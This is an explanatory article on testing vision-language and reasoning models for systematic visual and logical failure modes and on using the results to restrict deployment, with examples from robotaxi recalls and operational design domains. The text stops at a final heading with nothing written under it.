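# Testing AI systems for systematic visual and logical errors, and using the results to limit deployment

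## Failure modes, reliability and limits on use

Failure-mode testing looks for particular conditions under which an AI system goes wrong and measures how often it goes wrong under them. Some failures are visual, as when a system misreads dials but handles printed numbers without trouble. Others are logical, as when a system loses one premise from a long list and draws a conclusion that the full list would have ruled out. The tests exist mostly to inform decisions. A factory or hospital that knows how a system fails can narrow the uses it permits, ask the developer for a repair, or check every answer. People disagree about which of these is sensible.

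### Mistakes, error rates and failure modes

Suppose a company builds a system that reads measuring instruments from photographs, and it reads 950 out of 1,000 test pictures correctly. Its average error rate is 5%, but it could still fail much more often on some kinds of photographs than on others.

Of the 1,000 pictures, 960 show digital displays, and the system misreads 12 of them. The other 40 show round dials with a needle, and it misreads 38. The errors on digital displays look like isolated mistakes, and nobody can predict which picture will produce the next one. The errors on dials are a failure mode, a kind of error that recurs under conditions you can state. The advertised accuracy of 95% is correct for the whole set, but the system almost never works for someone who photographs only dials.

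The vocabulary comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and failure modes as the forms this departure can take. A fault is the cause of a failure, and it can lie dormant. For example, a fault in a system that reads instruments may cause no failure until the system encounters a dial. For testing, the definition of a failure mode should also include the conditions that trigger it, since it is hard to measure an error that you can't produce at will.

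Reliability is the ability to do what is required, without failure, for a stated period of use under stated conditions. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability therefore depends on both the system and its user, so the same model can be more reliable for one person than for another. Counting known faults is also not enough to establish reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

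So a test that hunts for faults and a test that estimates how often users will meet them are different tests, even when they use the same pictures. Zhao calls the hunt debug testing and the estimate acceptance testing, and compares them to driving practice and the driving examination: an instructor deliberately repeats the manoeuvres a pupil is bad at, while an examiner wants something closer to ordinary driving. Had the company gone looking for trouble and photographed 500 dials, its overall error rate would have been dreadful. That figure would also have told a particular customer very little. (Zhao's paper is a research agenda, and its full method for language models still awaits a trial.)

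### Where a visual error can arise

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, called visual tokens, that the language model can process alongside the question. It typically cuts the image into small square patches, converts each patch into a list, and then mixes information between patches so that each list also includes some information about the patch's surroundings.

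*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, processes images. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain. A further step adjusts these tokens to the format of the language model, which receives them as part of its prompt and produces an answer one token at a time.

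Each of those 256 tokens represents a square about 56 pixels on a side, while the needle of a gauge may be three pixels wide. Such fine detail may be lost before it reaches the language model.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. Either the model's internal numbers contain no evidence of red, or the evidence is there and the answer ignores it. The word "green" looks the same in both cases, so the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal numbers whether they contain evidence for the right answer. They ran it on more than 6,000 images, with questions about the colour, material or shape of an object. The evidence was sometimes missing, but this was the less common problem in the two models they examined.

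The probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Cautious lower bounds that allow for the probe's own mistakes are 77.5% and 61.0%, but they depend on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the object in question is highlighted or blurred. The percentages can't safely be applied to dials, because both models are small and no longer new, and a car's colour fills far more of a picture than a dial's needle does. The distinction between lacking evidence and failing to use it still applies, because a better encoder would do little for a model that already holds the evidence but doesn't use it.

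A model can recognise what an image shows and still answer a question about it wrongly because it gets a fact wrong. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a photograph of a moth and asked where the insect is native. The model answers the East Coast of North America. Asked separately whether the picture shows a pale tussock moth, it correctly says yes, but that moth is native to Asia and Europe.

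*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a longer list of twelve failure modes, picked by hand from the wrong answers of three models. The list includes miscounting and attaching the right colour to the wrong object. One entry covers reasoning errors, where the model perceives everything correctly but makes a mistake in the arithmetic or comparison.

### Where a logical error can arise

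A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. It still generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far, including the intermediate steps. This lets later steps build on earlier results, but an error in one step can carry into the next.

Some of these steps are deductions. A deduction is valid when the conclusion has to be true if all the premises are true. For example:

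> The pump must stop whenever the pressure is above 6 bar.
> The pressure is 8 bar.
> So the pump must stop.

Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. If the gauge reads 4 but the system misreads it as 8, the deduction is still valid, and the operator shuts down a pump unnecessarily. Better logic would not have prevented this, because the error was in the premise.

Suppose the system reads the gauge correctly as 4 and concludes that the pump may keep running. Both premises are true this time, but the inference is faulty because the rule covers only pressures above 6 bar, and the pump might have to stop because the oil is low. On most days the oil will be fine and the conclusion will happen to be true, so a test that marks only final answers would give the system full credit for bad reasoning.

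Researchers often use "reasoning failure" more loosely than this. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) applies it to any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. Both pump errors would qualify. That breadth is reasonable for a survey, but it is too coarse for someone who has to decide whether to replace the camera or distrust the logic. The survey does separate formal reasoning, which follows explicit rules as in logic or mathematics and includes deduction, from informal reasoning, which covers everyday and social judgment.

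Song and colleagues also single out robustness failures, where a model does well on a problem but badly on a slight variation of it. These are hard to treat as failure modes. A tester can write down a condition such as "round dials with a needle", but if a model solves a problem in one wording and fails it in another, and nobody can describe what separates the wordings, there is no obvious condition to write down.

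### Describing the limits of use

Bounded deployment is permission to use a system only for stated tasks, inputs and conditions. A driving licence valid only in daylight is an everyday example, since it lets the holder drive but sets a clear limit on when. Zhao's paper gives a hypothetical software example, a customer-support model that answers billing questions from a restricted account summary and can recommend passing a case to someone else, but cannot change the account.

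Setting limits like these requires knowing what conditions the system can handle. The car industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the written set of conditions under which a system is designed to work and may be used. Regulators use the idea when they approve automated vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for these vehicles, lists weather, geography, time of day and type of road among the possible conditions. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo stopped its San Francisco Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026 because forecasters expected heavy rain and flooding, as the L.A. Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

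Operating limits come from conditions that make a vehicle less safe, according to Hawkins in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York. For example, low sun can blind a camera, and ice lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. Once the limits are written down, the developer must show that the vehicle is safe inside them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and can then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. If the developer can't show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the limits, Hawkins advises considering tighter ones.

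Detecting when a limit on use applies may be difficult for a vision-language model. A company can check the weather forecast before it sends out its self-driving cars, but an instrument reader that isn't allowed to read dials would have to recognise that a photograph shows one. This is surely easier than reading the dial, but it is still a visual task that the model can get wrong.

The operational design domain records which conditions the system may meet, but not how often each will occur. Those frequencies are recorded in the operational profile, which Musa (1999), in slides on software reliability engineering, defines as the complete set of a system's functions with the probability of each. In Musa's telephone example, 18% of what the system handles is answered voice calls that don't involve a pager, 17% is unanswered calls of the same kind, and 15% is faxes. Two factories could use the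 instrument reader within identical written limits and still have very different profiles, because one has a few old dials in the basement and the other has them on every wall. Calculating an expected failure rate therefore requires both the test results and the profile.

### Restrict, repair or check

Waymo responded to its cars' failures in floods with both restrictions and repairs. In May 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. According to the L.A. Times, it tightened the weather limits on its cars and said it was working on additional software safeguards. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) adds that a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta despite a software update, and the company paused service there. In November its cars were stopping in flooded San Francisco streets and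 blocking traffic. This is a different failure from driving into the water, and it may or may not be related to the update.

This could mean that the repair failed and the limits were needed all along, or that the repair is unfinished and each pause leaves riders to find another way home in the rain. Evidence from one company's cars isn't enough to settle the question for language models, but people disagree about them in the same way.

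In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a repair removes the fault, while a restriction leaves it in place and is meant to keep it dormant. Checking each answer is closest to what they call fault tolerance, which means avoiding failures while faults are still present. Work by Vo and colleagues suggests how such a check might work. They trained probes to predict the likely kind of failure before a model had produced any of its answer, then sent each question to a matching remedy, such as image repair or outside facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points in this proof of concept, but the probes had only a weak signal for why a model that recognised the object still got the fact wrong.

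People disagree about whether to respond to a record of failures by restricting the system's use, repairing the system, or checking each answer. Advocates of restriction hold that a documented failure mode is a reason to keep the system out of the conditions that trigger it until someone shows that it works there. Advocates of repair regard most failures as temporary and expect that limits written for today's model will soon rule out uses that its successor handles well. Advocates of checking think failures are too irregular for any written list of conditions to catch, so people have to decide whether to trust the system one answer at a time.

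## How a test isolates one kind of error

To find which condition causes a system's errors, a test must change only that condition. The instrument reader in the earlier example misread 38 of 40 round dials, so the dials may be the cause. But if all 40 hang in the same dim basement, the cause could be the lighting, and the system would have misread any instrument there. In that case, a ban on dials would exclude well-lit ones that the system can read, and still allow its use on digital displays in the dark, which it would misread. Improving how it reads needles wouldn't fix the errors either.

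### From a suspicion to a failure mode

A suspicion can come from a customer's complaint, a set of old test results or an algorithm that searches for failures. The tester turns it into a hypothesis that might prove false, such as "the thinner the needle, the more often the system misreads the dial". Writing the hypothesis down before collecting results helps, because anyone who looks through enough wrong answers will find something the answers have in common. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) tested how well models count things in diagrams. Before one of the experiments, Liu registered eight predictions, four of which held.

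The test items should differ in needle width and in as little else as possible. Photographs from the web work poorly for this because the gauges with thin needles may also be older or farther from the camera. A program can draw the same gauge ten times, changing only the width of the needle.

Liu argues that earlier tests with diagrams made the drawings more crowded and the calculations harder at the same time, so a wrong answer could come from either. Liu instead asked two questions about the same drawing. For example, one small grid has 324,268 spanning trees (ways to connect all its points without forming a loop) but only 200 simple paths between two of its corners, although counting paths is the harder kind of problem in theory. Because the image is identical, any difference in accuracy has to come from the questions. But the questions differ in both the kind of problem and the size of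 the answer, and size turned out to matter far more, so Liu added 80 pairs whose answers are of similar size.

The answers need checking as well. A drawing program can record where it put the needle, but a bug could make the recorded answer wrong. Liu ran a second implementation of the calculations, which reproduced every answer on 344 test instances. People have to work out the answers when no program can. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) had two people separately solve each of their 1,391 visual puzzles, and kept a puzzle only if both agreed on a single correct answer.

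Testing people on the same items also shows whether people can solve them. If a dial's needle is one pixel wide and people can't read it either, the failure rate measures the picture's legibility more than the system's ability to read dials.

A system can also get the right answer without reading the dial. If most gauges in the test read 6 bar, a guess of 6 will usually be correct. The usual check is to remove the image and ask again. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, call the difference in accuracy with and without the image the visual gain. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, it was 48.2 percentage points on MMBench, a broad test of visual questions, but only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions from many subjects. Blurring the images can hardly lower a score that depends so little on them, so a small drop on MMMU-Pro would be weak evidence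 that the model sees well.

A visual gain near zero can mean either that the problems don't need their diagrams or that the models get nothing out of them. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the physics problems in the PhysReason benchmark. Average accuracy was 28.6% without the diagrams and 28.7% with them. It rose to 39.0% when the researchers replaced each diagram with a description written by a person, which favours the second explanation.

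Finally, the tester grades the answers and plots the failure rate against needle width. A flat line means the hypothesis was wrong. If failures jump below three pixels, the tester has found a condition that could go into a set of operating limits. Often the change is gradual, and a fitted curve describes it better than a cut-off. Liu used logistic regression, which models how the odds of success change with a factor. In the main model tested, each tenfold increase in the correct answer divided the odds of an exact answer by 2.38. So if the model is right half the time at one size, it should be right about 30% of the time when the answer is ten times as large.

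### Three types of test

Much of this way of testing language systems goes back to CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). A tester lists the capabilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and tries up to three types of test on each without looking inside the system. CheckList dealt only with text, but its types of test work just as well for images. The systems it covered date from 2019, so the reported failure rates are out of date.

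A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple questions with known answers that all test one capability. A vision question could show a clean drawing of a dial whose thick needle points straight at a printed number, and ask for the reading. To test logic, Ribeiro and colleagues told a question-answering model that Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor and asked who is more pessimistic. The model got every question of this form wrong.

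An **invariance test** changes the input in a way that shouldn't change the correct answer. A tester might repaint the wall behind the dial and check that the reading stays the same. To test for a logical error, a tester might swap the order of two questions given to a system that judges whether they mean the same thing. This swap changed two models' verdicts 4.4% and 2.2% of the time. The tester has to make sure that the correct answer stays the same. Saxena and colleagues found that turning pictures upside down reduced accuracy on MMBench more than 39 of 42 strong distortions did, but a flip also changes the correct answer to any question about which object is on top.

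A **directional expectation test** changes the input so that the answer should move in a known way. If the needle on an ordinary gauge turns clockwise, for example, the reading should go up. In a test of logic, a system that judges question A to mean the same as both B and C should also judge that B means the same as C. The two models broke this rule in 9.7% and 8.5% of cases.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which applies CheckList's ideas to newer language models, explains that invariance and directional tests don't need an answer key because they check the relation between two outputs. A factory could run them on thousands of unlabelled photographs. But a system that reads every dial as 5 would pass every invariance test, so some questions with known answers are still necessary.

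Ribeiro and colleagues produced many of their questions from templates, sentences with blanks that a program fills in, which make it easy to vary one thing at a time. They gave the question-answering model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the man and woman swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries the pattern reversed: the model was wrong 60.5% of the time when the wrong answer was a woman and 4.0% when it was a man. A tester who mixed the names and jobs at random would have missed this pattern and concluded only that the model was mediocre at negation.

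Ordinary benchmarks missed failures like these. BERT, an early language model, correctly judged the sentiment of 91.5% of film-review sentences that contained a negation, but failed on 84.8% of template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The method also seems to help testers find more problems. In a two-hour experiment with 18 participants, those given a list of capabilities and the template tools found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those who worked unaided. The groups were small and participants rated the bugs they found, although a new rater later gave nearly identical totals.

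Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial systems passed simple fairness checks, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this showed only that the systems weren't unfair enough to fail those checks.

### Adding degrees of severity

CheckList's invariance tests don't grade how severely the text is changed, so they can't distinguish a model that fails after the slightest rewording from one that fails only when the text is nearly unreadable. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) uses a language model to alter 100 grade-school maths problems with seven families of changes, at up to five levels of severity. Six families leave the correct answer unchanged, while the seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse or point out what is wrong.

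The table shows each model's collapse point, the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

| Family | What changes | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic variation | Wording | none | none | none | none |
| Input quality | Misspellings and garbled text | none | none | none | 2 |
| Structure and format | Layout | none | none | none | none |
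| Context interference | Irrelevant but plausible sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Context load | On-topic padding | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | Orders that contradict the task | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge boundary | The problem no longer has an answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A model that rewrites problems can easily spoil them, for instance by dropping a number, so Golsefid checked every candidate before accepting it. A structural check tested whether the necessary quantities were still there. For four of the families, a language model checked whether the new text still implied the original. Other model-based checks looked for faults specific to a family, such as an "irrelevant" sentence that turned out to matter, or an "unanswerable" question that had an answer. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed.

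The gate also distinguishes intended severity from measured severity. In five families, severity depends on how much of the text changed, measured as 1 − 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the old and new versions. A rewrite intended as level 3 but measured as level 2 counts as level 2. Conflicting instructions have their own scale, from a mild "perhaps" to a fake message from an administrator.

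Alongside accuracy, Golsefid reports stability, which is the average score when each answer is weighted by how much its problem was changed. Suppose a model solves a problem with 10% of its text changed and fails one with 40% changed. Its accuracy is 50%, but its stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%.

Between the original problems and level 5, o4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 98% to 65% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 94% to 46%. Much of the drop comes from one kind of problem, those with an impossible premise, which appear only at level 5. All the models except Phi-4-mini spotted the impossibility 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to work out a number. On problems with missing information, however, all four recognised that there was no answer at least 92% of the time. Both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also got through every change of wording, layout and surrounding text without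 reaching a collapse point.

The five levels of unanswerable problems are different kinds of question, in an order that Golsefid chose, rather than increasing amounts of one difficulty. A collapse at level 3 therefore means that a model has trouble with values nobody can know yet. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, appears to last longest on these problems, partly because its threshold is lower. Its accuracy on the original problems was 72%, so it counts as collapsed only below 58%, while o4-mini counts as collapsed below 78%. The four models are well behind current ones, so the method will probably stay useful longer than these results. Golsefid acknowledges that nobody compared the model-based checks with human judgment.

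Visual tests have a similar problem, because the distortions that look worst to people are not always the ones that lower a model's score most. Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of distortion to images, most of them at three strengths. A mild blur that mimics frosted glass lowered the MMBench scores of nine models by an average of 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness, which looks far worse to a person, lowered them by 1.6. A tester who ranks distortions by how bad they look may therefore set the wrong limits on deployment.

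### Finding the step that failed

Testers can know which condition triggers an error without knowing which step went wrong. If a system shuts down a pump by mistake, it may have misread the gauge or misapplied the rule. Error attribution is the attempt to determine which of these happened.

Testers usually ask the system to write down what the image shows before it answers, then pose the same question again with the correct contents as text and no image. If the system describes the image correctly but answers wrongly, the error is probably in its reasoning. If it misdescribes the image but answers correctly from the text, the error is probably in how it reads the image. Some errors fit neither pattern. In 29 of the wrong answers that Liu examined, the main model misread the drawing and also failed when given the correct contents as text, so correcting its reading might not have helped.

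*When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) points out that a transcription can look excellent and still omit the one detail the question depends on. If a model copies 39 of 40 gauges correctly but the question is about the fortieth, the transcription's 97.5% accuracy doesn't help answer it. Many mistakes in other details, however, may be harmless.

In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) score only the information that the question needs. For a question about the sum of two bars in a chart, that means the two bars' values. They test a model on each question in three ways. In the extraction test, the model reports the values. In the solving test, it gets the correct values as text and adds them. In the direct test, it answers from the image, as a user would expect.

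Models that passed the first two tests often failed the third. InternVL3.5-8B extracted the right values for 90.3% of chart questions and solved 97.6% from the correct values, yet answered only 66.6% correctly when asked directly. Wang and colleagues call an error a composition failure when the model succeeds at extraction and solving separately but fails the direct question. A tester who labeled every error as either "seeing" or "reasoning" would have misclassified these failures, which made up between 17.7% and 75.6% of direct errors, depending on the model and the images.

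Wang and colleagues trained models to write down the relevant information before answering, which repaired at least 92.5% of the composition failures they had diagnosed. The usual test method, which requires this step, may therefore miss errors that users will meet when they simply ask for an answer. The effect may be smaller in an ordinary test, because training is a stronger intervention than a prompt, but it is still worth asking the question directly as well.

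Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues raise a different doubt, that a model may use a visual detail it left out of its description. A reasoning model may also have worked on the puzzle before writing the description. The description is evidence of what the model saw, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. One of the models that Wang and colleagues tested answered 32.4% of questions about computer-drawn scenes correctly but extracted the right information for only 20.9%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since comparing two counts has few possible outcomes.

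Another way to estimate how many errors come from vision is to replace the image with a human description and measure the share of errors that disappear. Jaiswal and colleagues found that, with a human description in place of the diagram, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had previously failed, while LLaMA-4 Maverick solved only 7% of those it had failed. This suggests that better vision would help Gemini much more than LLaMA. However, human descriptions aren't equivalent to perfect vision. On the geometry problems, Gemini did slightly worse with them (67.0%) than with its own descriptions (71.4%).

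Two categories are also too few for some purposes. *MMErroR* (2026) uses four, adding misuse of outside knowledge and misunderstanding of the question. Recognising the moth but placing it on the wrong continent would count as misuse of outside knowledge.

### How much could be chance

Suppose the instrument reader misreads 12 of 100 drawings with a three-pixel needle. Another 100 drawings from the same program might have produced 9 failures, or 16. A 95% interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the one observed, using a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. Liu uses the Wilson interval:

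(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed failure rate, *n* is the number of items, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 failures in 100 drawings, the interval is 7% to 20%. That is little help to someone who would accept a 10% failure rate but not 15%, because the interval includes both. If the failure rate stayed the same in a larger test, with 48 failures in 400 drawings, the interval would narrow to 9% to 16%. Simpler formulas are unreliable when failures are rare or absent.

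The formula assumes that the items are independent. Golsefid's 4,473 tests were all made from 100 problems, and a model that can't solve one of them may fail dozens of its variants, so the tests provide less information than 4,473 independent tests would. Liu handled a similar difficulty by repeatedly resampling whole images, along with all the questions about each, and measuring how much the results varied. An interval can't correct for test drawings that look nothing like the gauges in the factory.

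To find out whether thin needles cause more errors than thick ones, the tester could draw 100 gauges twice, once with each needle. Say the system fails on 12 of the thick versions and 22 of the thin ones. The separate 95% confidence intervals for the two error rates are 7% to 20% and 15% to 31%. They overlap, which might suggest that the difference is luck.

Because the drawings come in pairs, comparing the results within each pair gives more information than the two failure rates alone. Suppose the system fails on both versions of 10 gauges, only the thick-needle version of 2, and only the thin-needle version of 12. The first 10 don't help show whether needle width matters. If width made no difference, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen about 1.3% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. The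 failure rates would be the same if the system failed on only the thick-needle version of 12 gauges and only the thin-needle version of 22. But a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time if width made no difference, so the evidence would be weak. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a tester publishes only the two failure rates.

Large studies run many such comparisons, and some will appear significant by chance. Among 24 comparisons with no real differences, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold on average. The Holm correction compares the smallest of the 24 p-values with 5% divided by 24, the next with 5% divided by 23, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. In one set of 24 comparisons by Liu, two remained significant after this correction.

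### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations depend on correct grading. A program can easily grade a numerical answer by comparing it with the right one, although someone still has to decide how to grade "roughly six". Liu counted an answer as wrong if the program couldn't interpret it, so a failure rate can include some failures to follow the required format. A person or, increasingly, another model has to grade longer answers.

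In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models as graders: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They took good answers to questions about images and inserted errors, such as the wrong colour for a car or the wrong percentage from a chart. They altered generated images in a similar way. People checked all of the more than 4,000 altered cases and marked which changes deserved a lower score and which were harmless.

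When the graders scored one answer about an image at a time with a plain prompt, their scores didn't change for 32% to 44% of the answers with real errors. Asking for separate scores on named aspects of quality reduced this to between 25% and 33%. When graders saw the good and bad answers side by side and had to choose, they failed to prefer the good one only 13% to 23% of the time with the plain prompt. For generated images, graders scoring one image at a time missed more than half of the errors in some set-ups. Graders occasionally named the error in their explanation but didn't change the score.

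Harmless changes also affected the scores. With the plain prompt, one model's score stayed the same for 44.1% of answers with a real error and 47.8% of answers with a harmless change, so the score changed almost as often when nothing was wrong. In side-by-side comparisons, graders tended to pick a winner even when both answers were equally good.

Suppose people would find 20 misread dials in 100, and a model grader misses 40% of them without raising any false alarms, so it reports 12. The interval of 7% to 20% then barely reaches the true rate. Collecting 400 drawings narrows the interval to 9% to 16%, which excludes the true rate. Khan and colleagues deliberately used subtle errors, so 40% would be too pessimistic for many tests. Missed errors are still worrying because they make a system look safer than it is.

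A tester can measure a grading model's errors by having people grade some of the same answers. Jaiswal and colleagues did this for the model that graded their physics and geometry solutions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did it for all 1,045 image descriptions in their attribution study, and the model and the people agreed on 92.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86.

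The grader agrees well with people, but may not agree well enough to support every conclusion. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report that the strongest models still got about 9% to 12% of puzzles wrong when the grader had judged their descriptions correct. For two recent leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the grader disagreed with people on 6% and 8% of descriptions. Some of the apparent reasoning errors could therefore come from bad descriptions that the grader wrongly accepted.

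An overall agreement rate can also hide the errors that matter most. A grader that is a vision-language model may misread the same thin needles as the system under test. It would then accept wrong readings where they are most common, and the plotted failure rate would look flat. Khan and colleagues recommend human review for tasks that depend on fine visual detail. For the dials, people should grade a sample at every needle width, including widths where the model grader flags no errors.

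## The view that documented failures should limit where a system is used

Suppose a test shows that the instrument reader fails on 2% of dials with thick needles and on 30% of dials with needles under three pixels wide. Advocates of restriction would let the factory use it only on dials with thick needles for now. They consider this normal rather than harsh, because engineers build every machine for particular conditions, write those conditions down, test the machine in them and forbid its use anywhere else.

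Perhaps the best argument for a restriction is that it requires less knowledge than a repair. To repair the reader, a developer has to find out why it fails on thin needles, and the cause may lie in the encoder, the language model or the way the two work together. The factory only has to know that thin needles are the problem, and it can act at once. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but carried on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads, according to the recall form it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It was still working on the final remedy when it filed the form on 6 May.

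Advocates also care about who bears the burden of proof. The University of York guidance puts it on the developer, so limits can be tightened without waiting for an accident. A documented failure strengthens the case for limits, because a factory that keeps using the reader on thin needles knowingly accepts that it will misread 30% of them. ISO, the international standards body, uses the phrase "informed safety" in *Road Vehicles* (2023), its standard for writing such limits. The phrase means that developers define what a system can and can't do, and tell its users.

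Such restrictions are provisional. ISO expects developers to widen or narrow the limits during development. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which covered a larger service area and a new type of vehicle, in a letter of 14 August. Waymo had requested this on 28 January, so a company that wants wider limits may have to wait half a year.

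### Writing the condition down

BSI takes its definition of an operational design domain from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The domain covers the conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function". Getting through one snowstorm doesn't add snow to a car's permitted conditions. Standardland's online glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only within a fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

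ISO sorts conditions into fixed scenery, the environment (mostly weather, light and radio connections) and things that move, such as traffic. Each limit has to be objective. A developer whose car can handle only light rain should write "less than 2.5 mm an hour", since people may disagree about what counts as light. For the instrument reader, "thin needles" would have to become something like "needles less than three pixels wide in the photograph". That width depends on the camera as well as the gauge, so the factory might solve part of its problem by having people take photographs from closer up.

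Broad terms can permit more than their author intended. Under ISO's rules, someone who permits a general category also permits all its standard subcategories, even those the document doesn't mention. Limits that permit "round dials" at the factory therefore also permit thin-needled ones, unless somebody excludes them. The tester has to find such an exception before anyone can write it into the document.

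The limit on one condition can also depend on another. In one of ISO's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in the rain. In another, it may continue through heavy rain for up to two minutes. The instrument reader might similarly be able to read thin needles in bright light but only thick ones in the basement. Linking limits this way avoids banning more uses than necessary, but someone has to test the combinations, and ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 combinations.

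Some limits on logical tasks would be easier to write. If a model tends to leave out a premise when a list has more than 40 rules, an ordinary program can count the rules before the model receives them, so nobody has to rely on the model to detect that the list is too long. A limit such as "no confusingly worded rules" would be much harder to enforce, because there is no agreed way to measure confusion.

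### Judging harm and choosing a response

The limit should depend on the harm a failure could cause as well as the failure rate. A system that misreads 30% of thin needles could be tolerable for reading office thermometers but dangerous for reading a boiler's pressure gauge. Regulators may also act before harm occurs. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents in construction zones. The incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but the department acted because people were working in those zones.

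The simplest response is to exclude the system from uses where it has failed, but a safeguard may be enough. For example, ISO lets a car switch to a reduced-performance mode as it approaches its limits. Similarly, the factory could use readings from thin needles in a weekly summary but require a person to confirm a reading before shutting down a pump. This is similar to checking every answer, except that the factory checks only where tests have shown a need.

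### Noticing that a condition no longer holds

A written limit has no effect unless someone or something detects when it applies. ISO distinguishes three sets of conditions: those a system was designed for, those in the place where people intend to use it, and those it currently faces. The intended place often has conditions the system wasn't designed for. ISO accepts that no written definition will cover everything that happens there, so it asks for objective boundaries and a safe way out when the system crosses one. It also asks that cars predict the crossing early enough to respond.

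A robotaxi can't follow a rule against driving through heavy smoke if its software can't detect the smoke. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software on 105 vehicles in July 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly around active emergencies.

An outside source can enforce a limit when the system can't recognize the conditions in which it fails. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a rule that lets local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and that cars already inside must leave. This works even for a car that can't detect smoke, if the officials send the notice in time. A factory could do something similar by putting a barcode on every gauge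 that the instrument reader is allowed to read. A conventional barcode scanner would then enforce the limit, so the vision-language model wouldn't have to detect when a needle is too thin for it to read.

### What the system does instead

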